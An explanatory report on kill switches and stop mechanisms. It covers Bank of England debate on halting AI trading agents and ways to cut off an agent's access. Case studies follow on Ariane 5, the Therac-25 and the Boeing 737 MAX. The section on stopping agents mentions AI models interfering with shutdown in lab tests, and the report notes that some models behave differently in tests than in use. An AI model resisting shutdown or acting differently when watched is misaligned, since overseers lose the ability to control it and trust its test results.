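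Breeden described three possible remedies. Authorities could check whether markets with AI agents are already resilient enough, or the agents' goals could include public policy aims. She also asked whether markets need guardrails, such as a circuit breaker or kill switch covering all trading, in case faulty AI models set off a "market meltdown". She posed this as a question for research and announced no rule, threshold or timetable. CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* described the speech as a potential shift, because the Bank had insisted for years that its existing rules could cope with AI.

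Such a stop would be a larger change in Britain than in the US, because European exchanges, including London's, rely mainly on halts in individual securities and have no equivalent of the S&P 500 thresholds.

Breeden also doubted that a person could approve everything an agent does. An agent that places one order a second would place 23,400 in a US trading day. Someone who needed ten seconds to check each order could approve 2,340 in that time, so a single agent would need ten people. Approval is much more practical for an agent that rearranges a pension fund's holdings once a week. A firm with a faster agent could still have people approve the few large decisions.

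Later in the year, Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, called for an AI kill switch (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*). An AI kill switch can mean a stop on trading or a stop on the AI models themselves, and only the first would resemble the guardrail in Breeden's speech. In November, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, warned that trading agents might collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

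The committee's own position, published on 26 November, was more cautious than a call for a market-wide stop. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the committee thought agents were still used only to a limited extent in the most important financial functions, and asked for safeguards to develop as firms give agents more authority.

### Project Logos

The Bank's main experiment on herding is Project Logos, a joint project with the Bundesbank (Germany's central bank) and two centres of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market in which large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, act as portfolio managers. The researchers will compare them with simpler managers that follow fixed rules.

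The comparison matters because fixed rules can also cause herding. If every manager must sell when prices become too volatile, they will all sell together even if none of them uses AI. Running both kinds of manager through the same conditions should show how much of the herding comes from the language models. The researchers also want to find which conditions strengthen or weaken herding, including how the agents interpret information and respond to constraints over time.

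The project's poster, BIS's *Project Logos*, lists amplification under stress and interventions that might change the agents' behaviour as topics to study. A trading halt would be a natural intervention to test. Language models have presumably been trained on a good deal of text about circuit breakers, and it would be useful to know whether they sell early when one is about to trigger.

BIS listed the project as ongoing in June 2026 and had given no results. Business Quarter still described the work as under way in late November. The planned output is a proof-of-concept report, so the first findings may reflect the simulation more than real markets. Because portfolio managers make decisions more slowly than order routers, the project will reveal little about a fault like Knight's. Some AI models also behave differently in tests than in real use, as Breeden noted in her speech, so a calm simulation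 would not prove that a real market would stay calm.

### How much trading do agents do?

Breeden said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, and added that this could change quickly. The Bank and FCA survey, published on 26 October, points the same way. Of the firms that answered in full, 80% had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people made. Business Quarter gives the figures for greater independence:

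| What the agents may do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Act within defined restrictions | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy | 22% |
| Act with broad autonomy | 2% |

Lewis Silkin reports that fewer than 10% of firms expected agents to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers, even counting planned uses. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide on trades by itself, according to a Financial Times report relayed by the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026).

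Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) points out that 196 firms responded to the survey but only 105 completed the full questionnaire, and that the results describe those firms and not the whole sector. Two percent of 105 is about two firms. The number of firms is also a poor measure of the size of their trades, since two large funds with independent agents could matter more than 50 small funds without them. Lewis Silkin adds that the ten largest respondents accounted for 43% of the AI systems in the survey.

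The categories may also understate how much firms depend on their agents. An agent that recommends trades counts as decision support even if a trader approves nearly every recommendation without checking it. Citigroup's trader similarly dismissed hundreds of warnings with one click. If many firms' agents recommended the same sale, human approval might delay the selling by minutes but barely reduce it.

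Even so, the evidence is fairly consistent that AI agents were not yet trading on their own at any large scale in 2026. There is little reason to rush a market-wide stop into use, but there is good reason to design one now, while mistakes in the design would still do little harm.

### What a stop for agents would need

Stopping only AI agents requires a way to distinguish their orders from everyone else's. European firms already have to know which algorithm is responsible for each order, but an algorithm's label does not show whether an AI model chose the trade. The boundary is also unclear, because a person may approve an agent's idea, or an agent may write an ordinary trading program that then runs without it. Legal 500 reports that the FCA plans to work on a framework covering agents' identity and the authority their owners delegate to them. The FCA has in mind agents that act for customers,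 but trading would need similar records.

If the labels are poor, the authorities have to stop everyone. Even with good labels, stopping only the agents could deepen a fall, because they might be supplying many of the orders to buy. The loss of such orders deepened falls in individual shares in May 2010.

The stop would also need a trigger that acts before prices have fallen far. Chicago's Stop Logic is a useful precedent because it checked orders that were about to trade. A version for agents might measure how many of them had switched to selling within the last few seconds. However, agents may also sell together for a good reason, such as a declaration of war, and a halt would then delay a necessary fall in prices.

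Frequent checks produce false alarms even when each check is rarely wrong. The London Stock Exchange is open for 510 minutes a day, so a system that checked for herding once a minute would make about 127,500 checks in a year of 250 trading days. If it were wrong once in 10,000 checks, it would halt the market without cause about 13 times a year. That rate might be tolerable if each halt lasted five seconds, but not if each closed the market for the day.

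Somebody must have the authority to use the stop. An exchange can halt its own market, but the same share may trade on several exchanges, and the agent's owner may be in another country. The US thresholds avoid this problem of authority because they are automatic and every exchange has agreed to them in advance. A stop that depended on judgement would need one person or body with the power to order it everywhere. Whoever held that power would face the pressure that delayed Knight's staff, to be sure before acting.

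The last requirement is a plan for open positions. A market-wide halt interrupts every firm's unfinished hedges at once, and firms may still have to make payments on losing futures positions while they cannot sell anything to raise the money. AI agents can also keep analysing news during the halt and prepare orders for the moment it ends. If they all prepare sell orders, trading will resume with a rush to sell, as it did in China. An opening auction would help by collecting orders for several minutes and finding one price at which most can trade. Exchanges could also require a person at each firm to approve its agents' return to trading.

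### Messages, access and processes

An AI agent works in a loop. The program around the model sends it instructions, recent messages and the results of its last action. The model then produces the next action, and the program carries it out. The simplest way to stop the agent is to tell it to stop in a message, but the model has to interpret that message like any other text.

An AI trading agent may not receive an instruction to stop until it has finished a long step. It may apply "stop selling" to only one share and continue selling the others. If it has handed part of the work to other agents, the instruction may never reach them. In laboratory tests, some AI models have also interfered with attempts to shut them down.

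A broker or exchange can cut off the agent's access by refusing every order that carries the agent's credentials, and this works regardless of how the model responds. Staff can also end the running program through the computer's operating system.

| Stop | What has to work | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Message to the agent | The agent receives, understands and obeys it | Any of its activity |
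| Block on its access | The broker or exchange recognises all of its credentials | The running program, resting orders and open positions |
| End of its process | Staff can reach every machine where it runs | Other copies, resting orders and open positions |

Neither of the stronger stops is complete. A block at one broker does not cover another, and ending one process does not stop a copy on another server. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) noted in November that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of interacting agents.

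A stop message is still useful because an agent that obeys it can finish a hedge or withdraw its orders in an orderly way, which it cannot do if its access is cut off abruptly. A firm could send the message first, then cut off access automatically if the agent is still sending orders after a second or two. For a market-wide stop, the exchanges themselves would have to refuse orders, since they cannot know how every firm's agents would respond to a message.

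## Ariane 5 and Therac-25: old software in new machines

A firm that cuts off a trading agent halfway through a hedge can usually complete the hedge another way, but a rocket that loses its guidance has only seconds to recover. On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5, a European rocket, broke up about 40 seconds into its launch sequence because two navigation computers had shut themselves down over a number the flight didn't need.

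Ariane 5's two inertial reference computers ran software from the earlier Ariane 4. The Therac-25, a Canadian radiotherapy machine, also reused code from its predecessors, and it gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. In both cases the old code had a good record, but that record was a poor guide because the machine around the code had changed. Ariane's computers stopped when they should have kept working, while the Therac-25 stopped too late and then let its operator restart the beam with one key.

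### A function left running after lift-off

The main account of the rocket's loss is the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996). Ariane 5 measured which way it was pointing and how it was moving with an inertial reference system, a unit containing gyroscopes, accelerometers and a computer. The unit sent its measurements to the rocket's main computer, which swivelled the engine nozzles to hold the course. The rocket carried two of these units, with identical hardware and software. One was active, and the other ran alongside it as a backup that the main computer could switch to.

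Before launch, each unit aligns itself by finding the vertical from gravity and north from the Earth's rotation. This works only while the rocket stands still. Once the rocket moves, the alignment function treats the movement as sensor error, and its results become meaningless.

Ariane 4's engineers let alignment continue for 50 seconds after the units entered flight mode, so that the ground equipment had time to regain control if the countdown was halted. The units entered flight mode nine seconds before ignition, and five seconds before ignition the launcher began operations that would take hours to reset. If controllers halted the countdown between those two points, they could still launch soon afterwards, as long as the units did not have to repeat an alignment of 45 minutes or more. The feature proved useful once, on Flight 33 in 1989.

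Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence from Ariane 4 and did not need the alignment function to run after lift-off. The engineers kept it so that the two launchers would have common software. The Inquiry Board presumed that they thought it unwise to change software that worked well. On Ariane 5, flight mode began three seconds before ignition, so alignment would continue for about 40 seconds after lift-off.

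The function ran on every flight, so it was neither dormant nor what aviation standards call deactivated code. The dormant part was the unit's reaction to an error in the function, which no Ariane 4 flight had triggered.

### A number too large for its space

One result of the alignment function was the horizontal bias, a measure of the alignment's precision. The bias depended on the horizontal velocity that the unit sensed. The program calculated it as a 64-bit floating-point number, which can hold very large values and fractions, and then converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold only whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767.

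The published report does not give the value that caused the failure, so suppose that the bias reached 8,000 on an Ariane 4 flight. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast. If the bias rose in proportion, it would reach:

8,000 × 5 = 40,000, which is more than 32,767

In binary, 40,000 is 1001110001000000, which has 16 digits, but the first digit of a 16-bit signed integer shows whether the number is negative. A computer that simply copied the digits would read them as −25,536. Ariane's computer instead detected that the number would not fit and raised an error.

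Programmers can protect a conversion against this, for example by substituting the largest number that fits:

```
if bias > 32767 then
    result = 32767
else
    result = convert(bias)
```

The engineers had found seven variables that could cause such an error and had protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to keep the computer's workload below 80%, and because they believed those three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. This was true of the horizontal bias on Ariane 4. But the project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, and the Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check the unprotected variables.

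### From the error to the break-up

The failure took little more than two seconds. The times below run from the start of the main engine's ignition sequence.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −3 s | Flight mode begins and alignment continues |
| About 7 s | Lift-off |
| 36.7 s | The conversion fails in the backup unit, which shuts down |
| About 0.05 s later | The conversion fails in the active unit, which also shuts down |
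| Immediately afterwards | The main computer swivels the nozzles to their limits |
| About 39 s | The rocket breaks up and destroys itself |
| 47 s | Alignment would have ended |

As the active unit shut down, it sent a diagnostic pattern describing its fault. The main computer read the pattern as flight data and made a large correction for a deviation that had not happened. This turned the rocket more than 20 degrees away from the airflow, and the boosters tore loose. A clearer signal might have prevented this misreading, but the main computer would still have had no guidance. The Inquiry Board considered the loss of the mission inevitable once both units had stopped.

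One stop mechanism, the self-destruct system, did work. It triggered automatically when the links between the boosters and the central stage broke, about 4 km up and 1 km from the launch pad. Because the trigger was a physical break, the false guidance data could not prevent it. The debris fell on mangrove swamp and savanna.

### Why shutting down was the wrong reaction

The units did what their specification required. After any error, a unit had to report the failure, save the details in memory and shut down its processor. It could not restart in flight, because working out the rocket's orientation again would have been too difficult.

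This is a sensible response to a random hardware fault. Suppose each unit has a one in 1,000 chance of breaking down during a flight, and one breakdown does not make the other more likely. The chance of losing both is:

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

It is safer for a faulty unit to shut down early, because it could steer the rocket off course if it kept running, and a healthy backup will almost certainly be available to take over.

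A software fault breaks the assumption behind this calculation. Two units that run the same program and sense the same movement will fail in the same way at nearly the same moment. If the chance of a number the program cannot handle is one in 1,000, the chance of losing both units is also about one in 1,000, a thousand times higher than if they failed independently. On Ariane 5 the chance was far higher still, because the rocket's normal trajectory produced such a number. The hardware in both units was still working when they switched off, and simulations after the accident reproduced the failure using the trajectory of the actual flight.

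The Board attributed the specification to the Ariane programme's habit of designing only for random hardware failures. Engineers had assumed software was correct until shown to be faulty, and the Board preferred the opposite assumption. It also recommended that sensors never stop sending their best available data. *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency's announcement of the findings, promised that the units would no longer shut down their processors when they detected a fault, and that alignment would end after lift-off.

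If sensors must always keep sending data, a broken gyroscope can send wrong figures that look reasonable, and nothing then prompts the main computer to switch to the backup. The Board also recommended confining an error, where possible, to the task in which it occurs, which avoids much of this problem. The failed conversion was part of alignment, so the unit could have abandoned alignment and kept calculating the rocket's orientation. Designers would have to decide in advance which tasks the unit can do without, though this would have been easy for Flight 501.

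Two units with different software might also have avoided a joint failure. But both teams of programmers would have worked from a specification that omitted Ariane 5's trajectory. They could have made the same assumption about the horizontal bias, and the backup would then not have protected against the error.

### Interlocks that hid the errors

The earlier Therac machines had this kind of backup because their protective circuits did not depend on the software. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a Canadian state-owned company, left many of these safeguards out of the Therac-25. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) is the fullest account of what followed. There was no official investigation, so Leveson and Turner relied on lawsuits and regulators' records and could learn little about how AECL had managed its software.

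The Therac-25 treated shallow tumours with a beam of electrons, which magnets spread out to a safe concentration. For deeper tumours it used X-rays, which it produced by firing a beam with about 100 times the current at a target. The X-rays then passed through a filter that absorbed much of their energy. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each type of treatment. The main danger was that the high-current beam would fire without the target and filter in its path.

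The Therac-6 and Therac-20 were developed from machines that could work without a computer, and they kept the standard hardware interlocks. For the Therac-25, AECL replaced many interlocks with software checks and reused routines from both earlier machines. One programmer wrote the software over several years, apparently with very little documentation.

The Therac-20 had already shown signs of a dangerous software error, but nobody recognised them until patients had died. Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiation therapy centre at the University of Chicago, had noticed that the machine's fuses and breakers sometimes tripped three times a week when a new class of students began using it, then gave no trouble for months. After hearing about the Therac-25 accidents, he found by experiment that certain ways of editing the treatment data blew the fuses. The cause was the same software error as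 on the Therac-25, but the Therac-20 had a separate circuit that kept the beam from turning on, so the error was only a nuisance.

The Therac-20's safety record therefore depended on both its software and its interlocks. For the Therac-25, AECL kept the software but removed much of the protection the interlocks had provided. Its March 1983 safety analysis excluded software errors, so it could not show the effect of this change. The analysis gave a probability of one in 100 billion that the computer would select the wrong energy, without justifying the figure.

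### The eight-second error

On 21 March 1986 an operator at the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons. This was a common mistake because most treatments used X-rays. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter, pressed the return key to accept the other values and started the beam. She was experienced and typed quickly.

The program ran several tasks at once, which shared values in memory. One read the keyboard, another prepared the beam and a third positioned the turntable. Preparing the beam included setting several magnets, which took about eight seconds. The program should have checked for changes to the prescription throughout that time, but it cleared a flag too early and so stopped checking after the first of several short delays. In the example below, all the times except the eight seconds are invented.

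| Time | Operator | Beam settings | Turntable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Reaches the bottom of the screen with "x" entered | X-ray, magnets start to set | X-ray |
| 3 s | Moves up and changes "x" to "e" | X-ray | Begins moving to electron |
| 7 s | Returns to the bottom of the screen | X-ray | Electron |
| 8 s | Sees that the beam is ready | X-ray, magnets set | Electron |

Programmers call this a race condition, because the outcome depends on which task reaches the shared values first. The screen showed the corrected prescription, so the operator could not see that the beam settings were wrong. The software also appears to have had no check that the beam and turntable matched.

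AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day without reproducing the fault, and the centre began using it again on 7 April. Four days later, the same operator made the same correction and another patient received an overdose. Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, worked with her to repeat what she had done, and with practice he could produce the error at will. An AECL engineer could not reproduce it until Hager told him that he had to type fast. A slow, careful tester was therefore less likely to find the error than an experienced operator with a full list of patients.

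### Why operators pressed on

In the first Tyler accident, the machine stopped after a moment and displayed "Malfunction 54". A sheet attached to the machine explained this only as a "dose input 2" error. An AECL technician later testified that this meant the dose was either too high or too low. The screen showed 6 of the 202 requested units as delivered, and the operator pressed "P", for proceed.

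The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up when the beam came on again. The operator could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. Simulations later suggested that he received 16,500 to 25,000 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation) instead of the 180 his doctors had prescribed. He died five months after the accident. The second Tyler patient died within three weeks.

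The Therac-25 could stop in two ways. A "treatment suspend" required a complete reset, but after a "treatment pause" the operator could resume by pressing "P", up to five times. Malfunction 54 caused only a pause. Pauses were routine, and a therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate faults on some days. The operator's manual did not explain the malfunction codes. *Medical Devices*, Leveson's appendix to a book on software safety, describes an operator from one of the accidents who testified that she had become insensitive to the messages. Her instructors had told her of so many safety mechanisms that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible.

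A clinic with ten harmless pauses a day, 250 days a year, would have 5,000 in two years. An operator who pressed "P" each time would have been right every time before the first accident, and little in the message would have shown that the next pause was different.

Habit was only part of the reason the operator in Tyler pressed "P". The screen showed too small a dose because the radiation had overwhelmed the chambers that measured it, and the obvious response was to give the rest. An operator who had never seen a false alarm, and who read the screen carefully, might have done the same. Citigroup's trader was similarly reassured by a screen that showed the expected number.

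An overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, eight months earlier had been a warning. The display showed "no dose" after each attempt, and the operator pressed "P" four times before the machine suspended treatment. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads. In November 1985 Canada's radiation regulator asked AECL to make dose-rate faults suspend treatment. Leveson and Turner found that AECL instead reduced the number of retries from five to three. If the machine in Tyler had suspended treatment after the first dose, the patient might have been spared the second.

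The automatic stop was also too slow. It needed three high readings in a row, presumably so that one stray reading would not interrupt a treatment, and this took 0.3 seconds. If the first Tyler patient received 16,500 rads at a steady rate in that time, the beam would have passed the prescribed dose after:

180 ÷ 16,500 × 0.3 s ≈ 0.003 s

No operator could have reacted within three milliseconds. The Therac-25 itself had to block the wrong settings before the beam came on, or cut the beam off after its first pulse. AECL later added a single-pulse shutdown in the software and another in a separate circuit.

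### A counter that returned to zero

A different software error caused an overdose in Yakima, Washington, on 17 January 1987. While the machine was setting up, the program ran the same test hundreds of times and added one to a counter on each pass. Any number other than zero meant that the program had to check the turntable's position. The counter occupied one byte, which can hold nothing larger than 255, so on every 256th pass it went back to zero:

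255 + 1 → 0

The program then skipped the check. The operator gave the "set" command at such a moment, while the turntable was still in the position for lining up the patient. The beam came on at full energy with only a mirror in its path. The machine paused, and the operator pressed "P" to try again. Over the two attempts, the patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of the prescribed 86. He died in April.

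Ordinary testing could easily have missed this. If every pass was equally likely to coincide with the command, a tester who gave the command 100 times would have had about a 68% chance ((255/256)¹⁰⁰) of never hitting the zero.

In both this accident and the loss of Ariane 5, a number became too large for the space allotted to it. Ariane's computer detected the overflow and shut down a unit that the rocket needed for guidance. The Therac-25's counter overflowed without raising an error, and the machine turned on the beam when it should have blocked it. In one sense Ariane failed closed and the Therac-25 failed open, but shutting down was safe only for the Therac-25, because its beam could stop at any moment without harming the patient.

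AECL corrected the counter by setting it to a fixed nonzero number on every pass. In February 1987, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its Canadian counterpart had the company advise hospitals to stop routine use of the machine. The final list of changes, in July, included an independent sensor for the turntable and a full suspension after any fault in measuring the dose. Ed Miller, an FDA official, wrote that he could not be certain that no dangerous software errors remained, but he was confident that the new safeguards would prevent catastrophic results even if some did. An AECL manager said changes planned after the Tyler accidents would have prevented the one in Yakima, but the company had still not installed them nine months later.

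### When proven code is safer

There is a good case for reusing old software, because years of service expose errors that testing misses and every change can introduce new ones. Rewriting Ariane's alignment function might well have introduced a worse error than the one already in it.

If a program has run 3,000 times without failing, one can be 95% confident that it fails less than about once in 1,000 runs, provided that future runs resemble past ones. Ariane 4's trajectory could not push the horizontal bias past its limit, so another thousand successful Ariane 4 flights would not have shown whether the software would work on Ariane 5.

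The Therac-25's software was reliable in the ordinary sense. Leveson points out that it worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone, and AECL took this as proof of safety. But an error that rare is tolerable only when the consequence is minor, such as a blown fuse, and this one could kill patients.

Proven code is safer when the new machine gives it the same range of inputs and at least the same protection against its mistakes. Ariane 5 did not meet the first condition, nor did Knight's servers when a reused flag activated retired code, and the Therac-25 did not meet the second. A manufacturer can remove that protection without changing the program, by leaving out a circuit that seems redundant. Leveson's 2017 follow-up, *The Therac-25*, reported that software still often replaced standard interlocks in medical devices, aircraft and nuclear plants, and often controlled the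 hardware backups that remained.

Leveson argued that rewriting a whole program to get a clean, simple design may often be safer than reusing it. That is plausible for the Therac-25, whose design made its errors hard to find by testing. But if AECL had rewritten the software the same way, with one programmer and little documentation, the new version might have been no better.

Switching off the alignment function at lift-off would have prevented the Ariane 5 failure without a software rewrite. Engineers could also have exposed the problem by putting a real inertial reference unit on a moving table and feeding it simulated acceleration signals for an Ariane 5 flight. The project had planned to include real units in its full flight simulations but dropped this in 1992, partly because the units were supposed to have passed their own tests already. The Inquiry Board accepted the technical arguments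 for this decision but saw a definite risk in treating previous use on Ariane 4 as validation.

The Board recommended that engineers identify every assumption in the flight software about the values it would receive, and check each one against the equipment's limits. This is a great deal of work for a whole launcher, but finding the alignment error would have taken little, because the engineers had already listed the seven variables at risk and needed only to compare them with the new trajectory.

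## Boeing 737 MAX and Deepwater Horizon: stop controls that did not stop the harm

Switching off one unneeded function would have saved the first Ariane 5, but stopping a dangerous function does not always prevent the harm. On 10 March 2019, the pilots of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 switched off the function that was endangering them, but the same switches cut the power they needed to undo its effects, and they crashed about three minutes later. Nine years earlier, the last automatic stop on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon probably operated, but it punctured a pipe and reopened a well that the crew had sealed a few minutes before.

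### How one sensor could push the nose down

The horizontal stabiliser is the small wing at an airliner's tail. On a Boeing 737 the whole stabiliser tilts. Pilots adjust its angle, which they call trimming, so that the aircraft flies steadily without constant pressure on the control column. To raise or lower the nose more quickly, they pull or push the column, which moves the elevators, hinged panels at the back of the stabiliser. If the stabiliser tilts too far, a pilot has to pull very hard on the column to keep the nose up.

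The 737 MAX had a new function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It tilted the stabiliser to improve the aircraft's handling at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the final report of Indonesia's transport safety committee on the Lion Air crash, explains how it worked:

1. A vane on each side of the nose measured the angle of attack. One of two flight computers ran MCAS on each flight, using only the vane on its own side.
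2. If a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up, and the reading passed a threshold, MCAS tilted the stabiliser to push the nose down.
3. If the reading then fell far enough, MCAS moved the stabiliser back.
4. A pilot could stop or reverse the movement with electric trim switches on the control wheel. But if the reading was still too high five seconds after the system reset, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

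A vane stuck at a high reading could therefore trigger MCAS repeatedly. The design relied on pilots using the trim switches to restore the stabiliser completely each time. In the invented example below, each activation moves the stabiliser by two units, and lower numbers mean more nose-down trim.

| | Pilot restores all of it | Pilot restores half of it |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| After first activation | 3.5 | 3.5 |
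| After pilot trims | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| After second activation | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| After pilot trims | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| After third activation | 3.5 | 1.5 |

On other 737s, pulling back on the control column activated a switch beneath it that blocked any nose-down movement of the stabiliser. Pilots would pull back by instinct. MCAS had to work while a pilot was pulling back, so Boeing disabled this switch whenever MCAS was active.

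Boeing had also intended every MAX to display "AOA DISAGREE" when the two vanes' readings differed by at least 10 degrees for 10 seconds. By mistake, the software showed the message only on aircraft with an optional indicator, which about 20% of airlines had chosen but Lion Air had not. Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017, decided that it did not affect safety and scheduled a correction for 2020. The message might not have helped much, because its checklist listed possible errors in speed and altitude readings but no actions for pilots to take.

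### Two Lion Air crews

The kill switch was a pair of cut-out switches beside the thrust levers. Moving either one to CUTOUT disconnected power from the motor that tilted the stabiliser, so neither MCAS nor the pilots' electric trim switches could move it. The pilots could still move the stabiliser mechanically by turning a large wheel on either side of the central console.

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air crew flying from Denpasar to Jakarta used these switches. According to KNKT's findings, quoted by AirInsight, the pilots "eventually observed and recognized" the stabiliser's movement, cut the power and continued with the manual wheel. They landed safely. The next day another crew took off in the same aircraft as Lion Air Flight 610 and had the same failures. They kept control for about 10 minutes, according to Fortune (2018), before a dive killed all 189 people aboard. AirlineRatings' *Lion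 Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* says that the second crew did not follow the cut-out procedure.

Roger Cox, a retired US accident investigator, asked in Fortune why one crew had coped and the next had not. The Indonesian findings partly explain this. Both crews struggled to hold their flight path. Their MAX training had not repeated the procedure for a runaway stabiliser, and nothing in the cockpit immediately linked the falling nose to it. The faulty vane also fed the stall warning, which shakes the control column, so the pilots had a more obvious alarm to deal with. The word "runaway" also suggests continuous movement, but MCAS stopped whenever a pilot trimmed and started again seconds later.

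The first crew's landing proves that the switches could save the aircraft, but it is weak evidence of how many crews would have thought to use them.

### A wheel too hard to turn

The Ethiopian pilots had better information than the Lion Air crew. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing issued a bulletin and the FAA issued an emergency directive. Both told crews to counter unwanted nose-down movement with electric trim and, if necessary, to cut power to the electric trim and turn the trim wheel by hand. Ethiopian investigators concluded that the pilots of Flight 302 knew of these instructions, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*.

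The sequence below combines a flight summary from the French air accident investigator BEA with details of the cockpit recording from AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. It also uses passages from the preliminary report that a contributor reproduced in the pilots' forum thread *Ethiopian airliner down in Africa*.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
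| 05:38 | Take-off from Addis Ababa, with the stabiliser set to 5.6 units |
| 05:40:37 | The pilots cut power to the stabiliser motor |
| 05:41:09 | Both pilots strain at the trim wheel and remark that it is not working |
| 05:43:04 | The captain asks the first officer to pull up with him and says it is not enough |
| 05:43:11 | Two brief electric trim inputs move the stabiliser from 2.1 to 2.3 units |
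| About 05:43:43 | The recording ends |

The cut-out stopped MCAS, but the stabiliser stayed where it was when the power went off. According to Aviation Week's *ET302 Interim Report Fingers MAX Flight-Control System, Offers No Analysis*, the pilots had corrected only part of the nose-down movement by then. They had to hold the column back to keep the nose up, which set the elevators against the stabiliser. The air pressed hard on both, and the pilots were trying to turn the trim wheel against that load.

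Speed made the load worse. AVweb's *Report At Odds With Claim That Ethiopian Pilots Followed Boeing Guidance (Updated)* notes that engine power never fell below 94%, an unusually high setting. The automatic throttle was responding to the faulty vane and did not reduce thrust, according to FlightGlobal, and the aircraft accelerated towards 340 knots. Air loads rise roughly with the square of speed, so compared with 250 knots, the load at the same angles would be:

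(340 ÷ 250)² ≈ 1.85 times as great

Easing the column forward would have taken some load off the stabiliser and made the trim wheel easier to turn, but it would also have let the nose drop when the aircraft had little height to spare.

After about two and a half minutes, electric trim moved the stabiliser again. Electric trim does not work with either switch at CUTOUT, so the pilots had almost certainly restored the power, although the forum contributor found no mention in the report of them discussing it. They regained only 0.2 units, which left the stabiliser more than three units below its take-off setting, though some of that difference would be normal as an aircraft speeds up. Restoring the power also let MCAS act again. The aircraft dived at up to 33,000 feet a minute, or about 170 metres a second, and all 157 people aboard died.

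### What the older switches could do

On earlier 737s, one of the two switches disabled automatic trim but left the pilots' electric trim working. According to the Wikipedia article *Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302*, both switches on the MAX disabled all electrical control of the stabiliser. With the older arrangement, a crew could have stopped MCAS and then used the motor to reverse its trim changes.

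There is a reasonable case for the newer design, because pilots seldom know in the first few seconds whether a fault lies in the automatic system, the motor or the wiring of their own trim switches, and removing all power covers all three. The older switches would also have helped only a crew that moved only the correct one. According to AirlineRatings, the Lion Air procedure was to move both, which leaves only the manual trim wheel on either design.

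Still, the choice mattered more on the MAX than on earlier models. MCAS was a new automatic function that could push the stabiliser far out of position, and the motor was the only quick way to bring it back.

### How fast would pilots react?

Boeing had rated the hazard of MCAS activating by mistake as "major", a middle category below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". KNKT describes simulator sessions in which MCAS ran to its limit and beyond before the pilots responded. They recovered by pulling on the column alone, so Boeing counted the cut-out switches as available but unnecessary.

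The assessment also covered a case in which MCAS ran for the equivalent of three seconds. Boeing judged this less serious at low speed than a full activation and did not test it with pilots at low speed. US certification rules use the same figure, requiring an airliner to remain controllable after the trim system has moved for three seconds. A separate rule on automatic flight systems assumes only that a pilot starts to correct a malfunction "within a reasonable period of time".

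Boeing told the Indonesian investigators in 2019 that pilots would readily notice the trim wheel turning, the flight path changing or the column getting heavier. It said they would recognise continuous nose-down movement as a runaway and follow the procedure. Boeing's conclusions do not cover a function that pauses each time a pilot trims and then starts again. The crew of Lion Air 610 flew for about 10 minutes without using the switches, and the investigators called it inappropriate to rely on pilots remembering the procedure.

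Boeing had assumed that pilots would need very little time to detect a problem and identify it. Both Lion Air crews noticed at once that something was wrong. The first crew took some time to work out what it was, and the second never did.

### The dispute over the Ethiopian crew

Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (EAIB) published its final report, *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report B737*, on 23 December 2022. It gave one probable cause, MCAS's repeated nose-down inputs in response to a faulty reading. Fear of Landing's *Controversy Surrounds Final Report on Ethiopian flight 302* counts ten contributing factors, all concerning MCAS and Boeing. According to AeroInside, one of them was Boeing's failure to answer the airline's safety questions, when answers would have cleared up the crew's confusion.

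The US National Transportation Safety Board accepted that MCAS played a part in the crash. According to Flightradar24, it proposed adding to the probable cause that Ethiopian Airlines had not prepared its crews to respond as the bulletin and directive described, and that the aircraft had struck a foreign object. The board said in a news release that it was taking the unusual step of publishing its comments because the Ethiopian report had left them out (NTSB, 2022).

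AIN (2022) reports that the board's main technical point was that the forces on the column would have stayed manageable after the cut-out if the pilots had fully countered MCAS with electric trim before cutting the power. The board also faulted them for leaving the automatic throttle on. The Ethiopian report questioned whether the electric trim had worked properly, according to AAA (2023).

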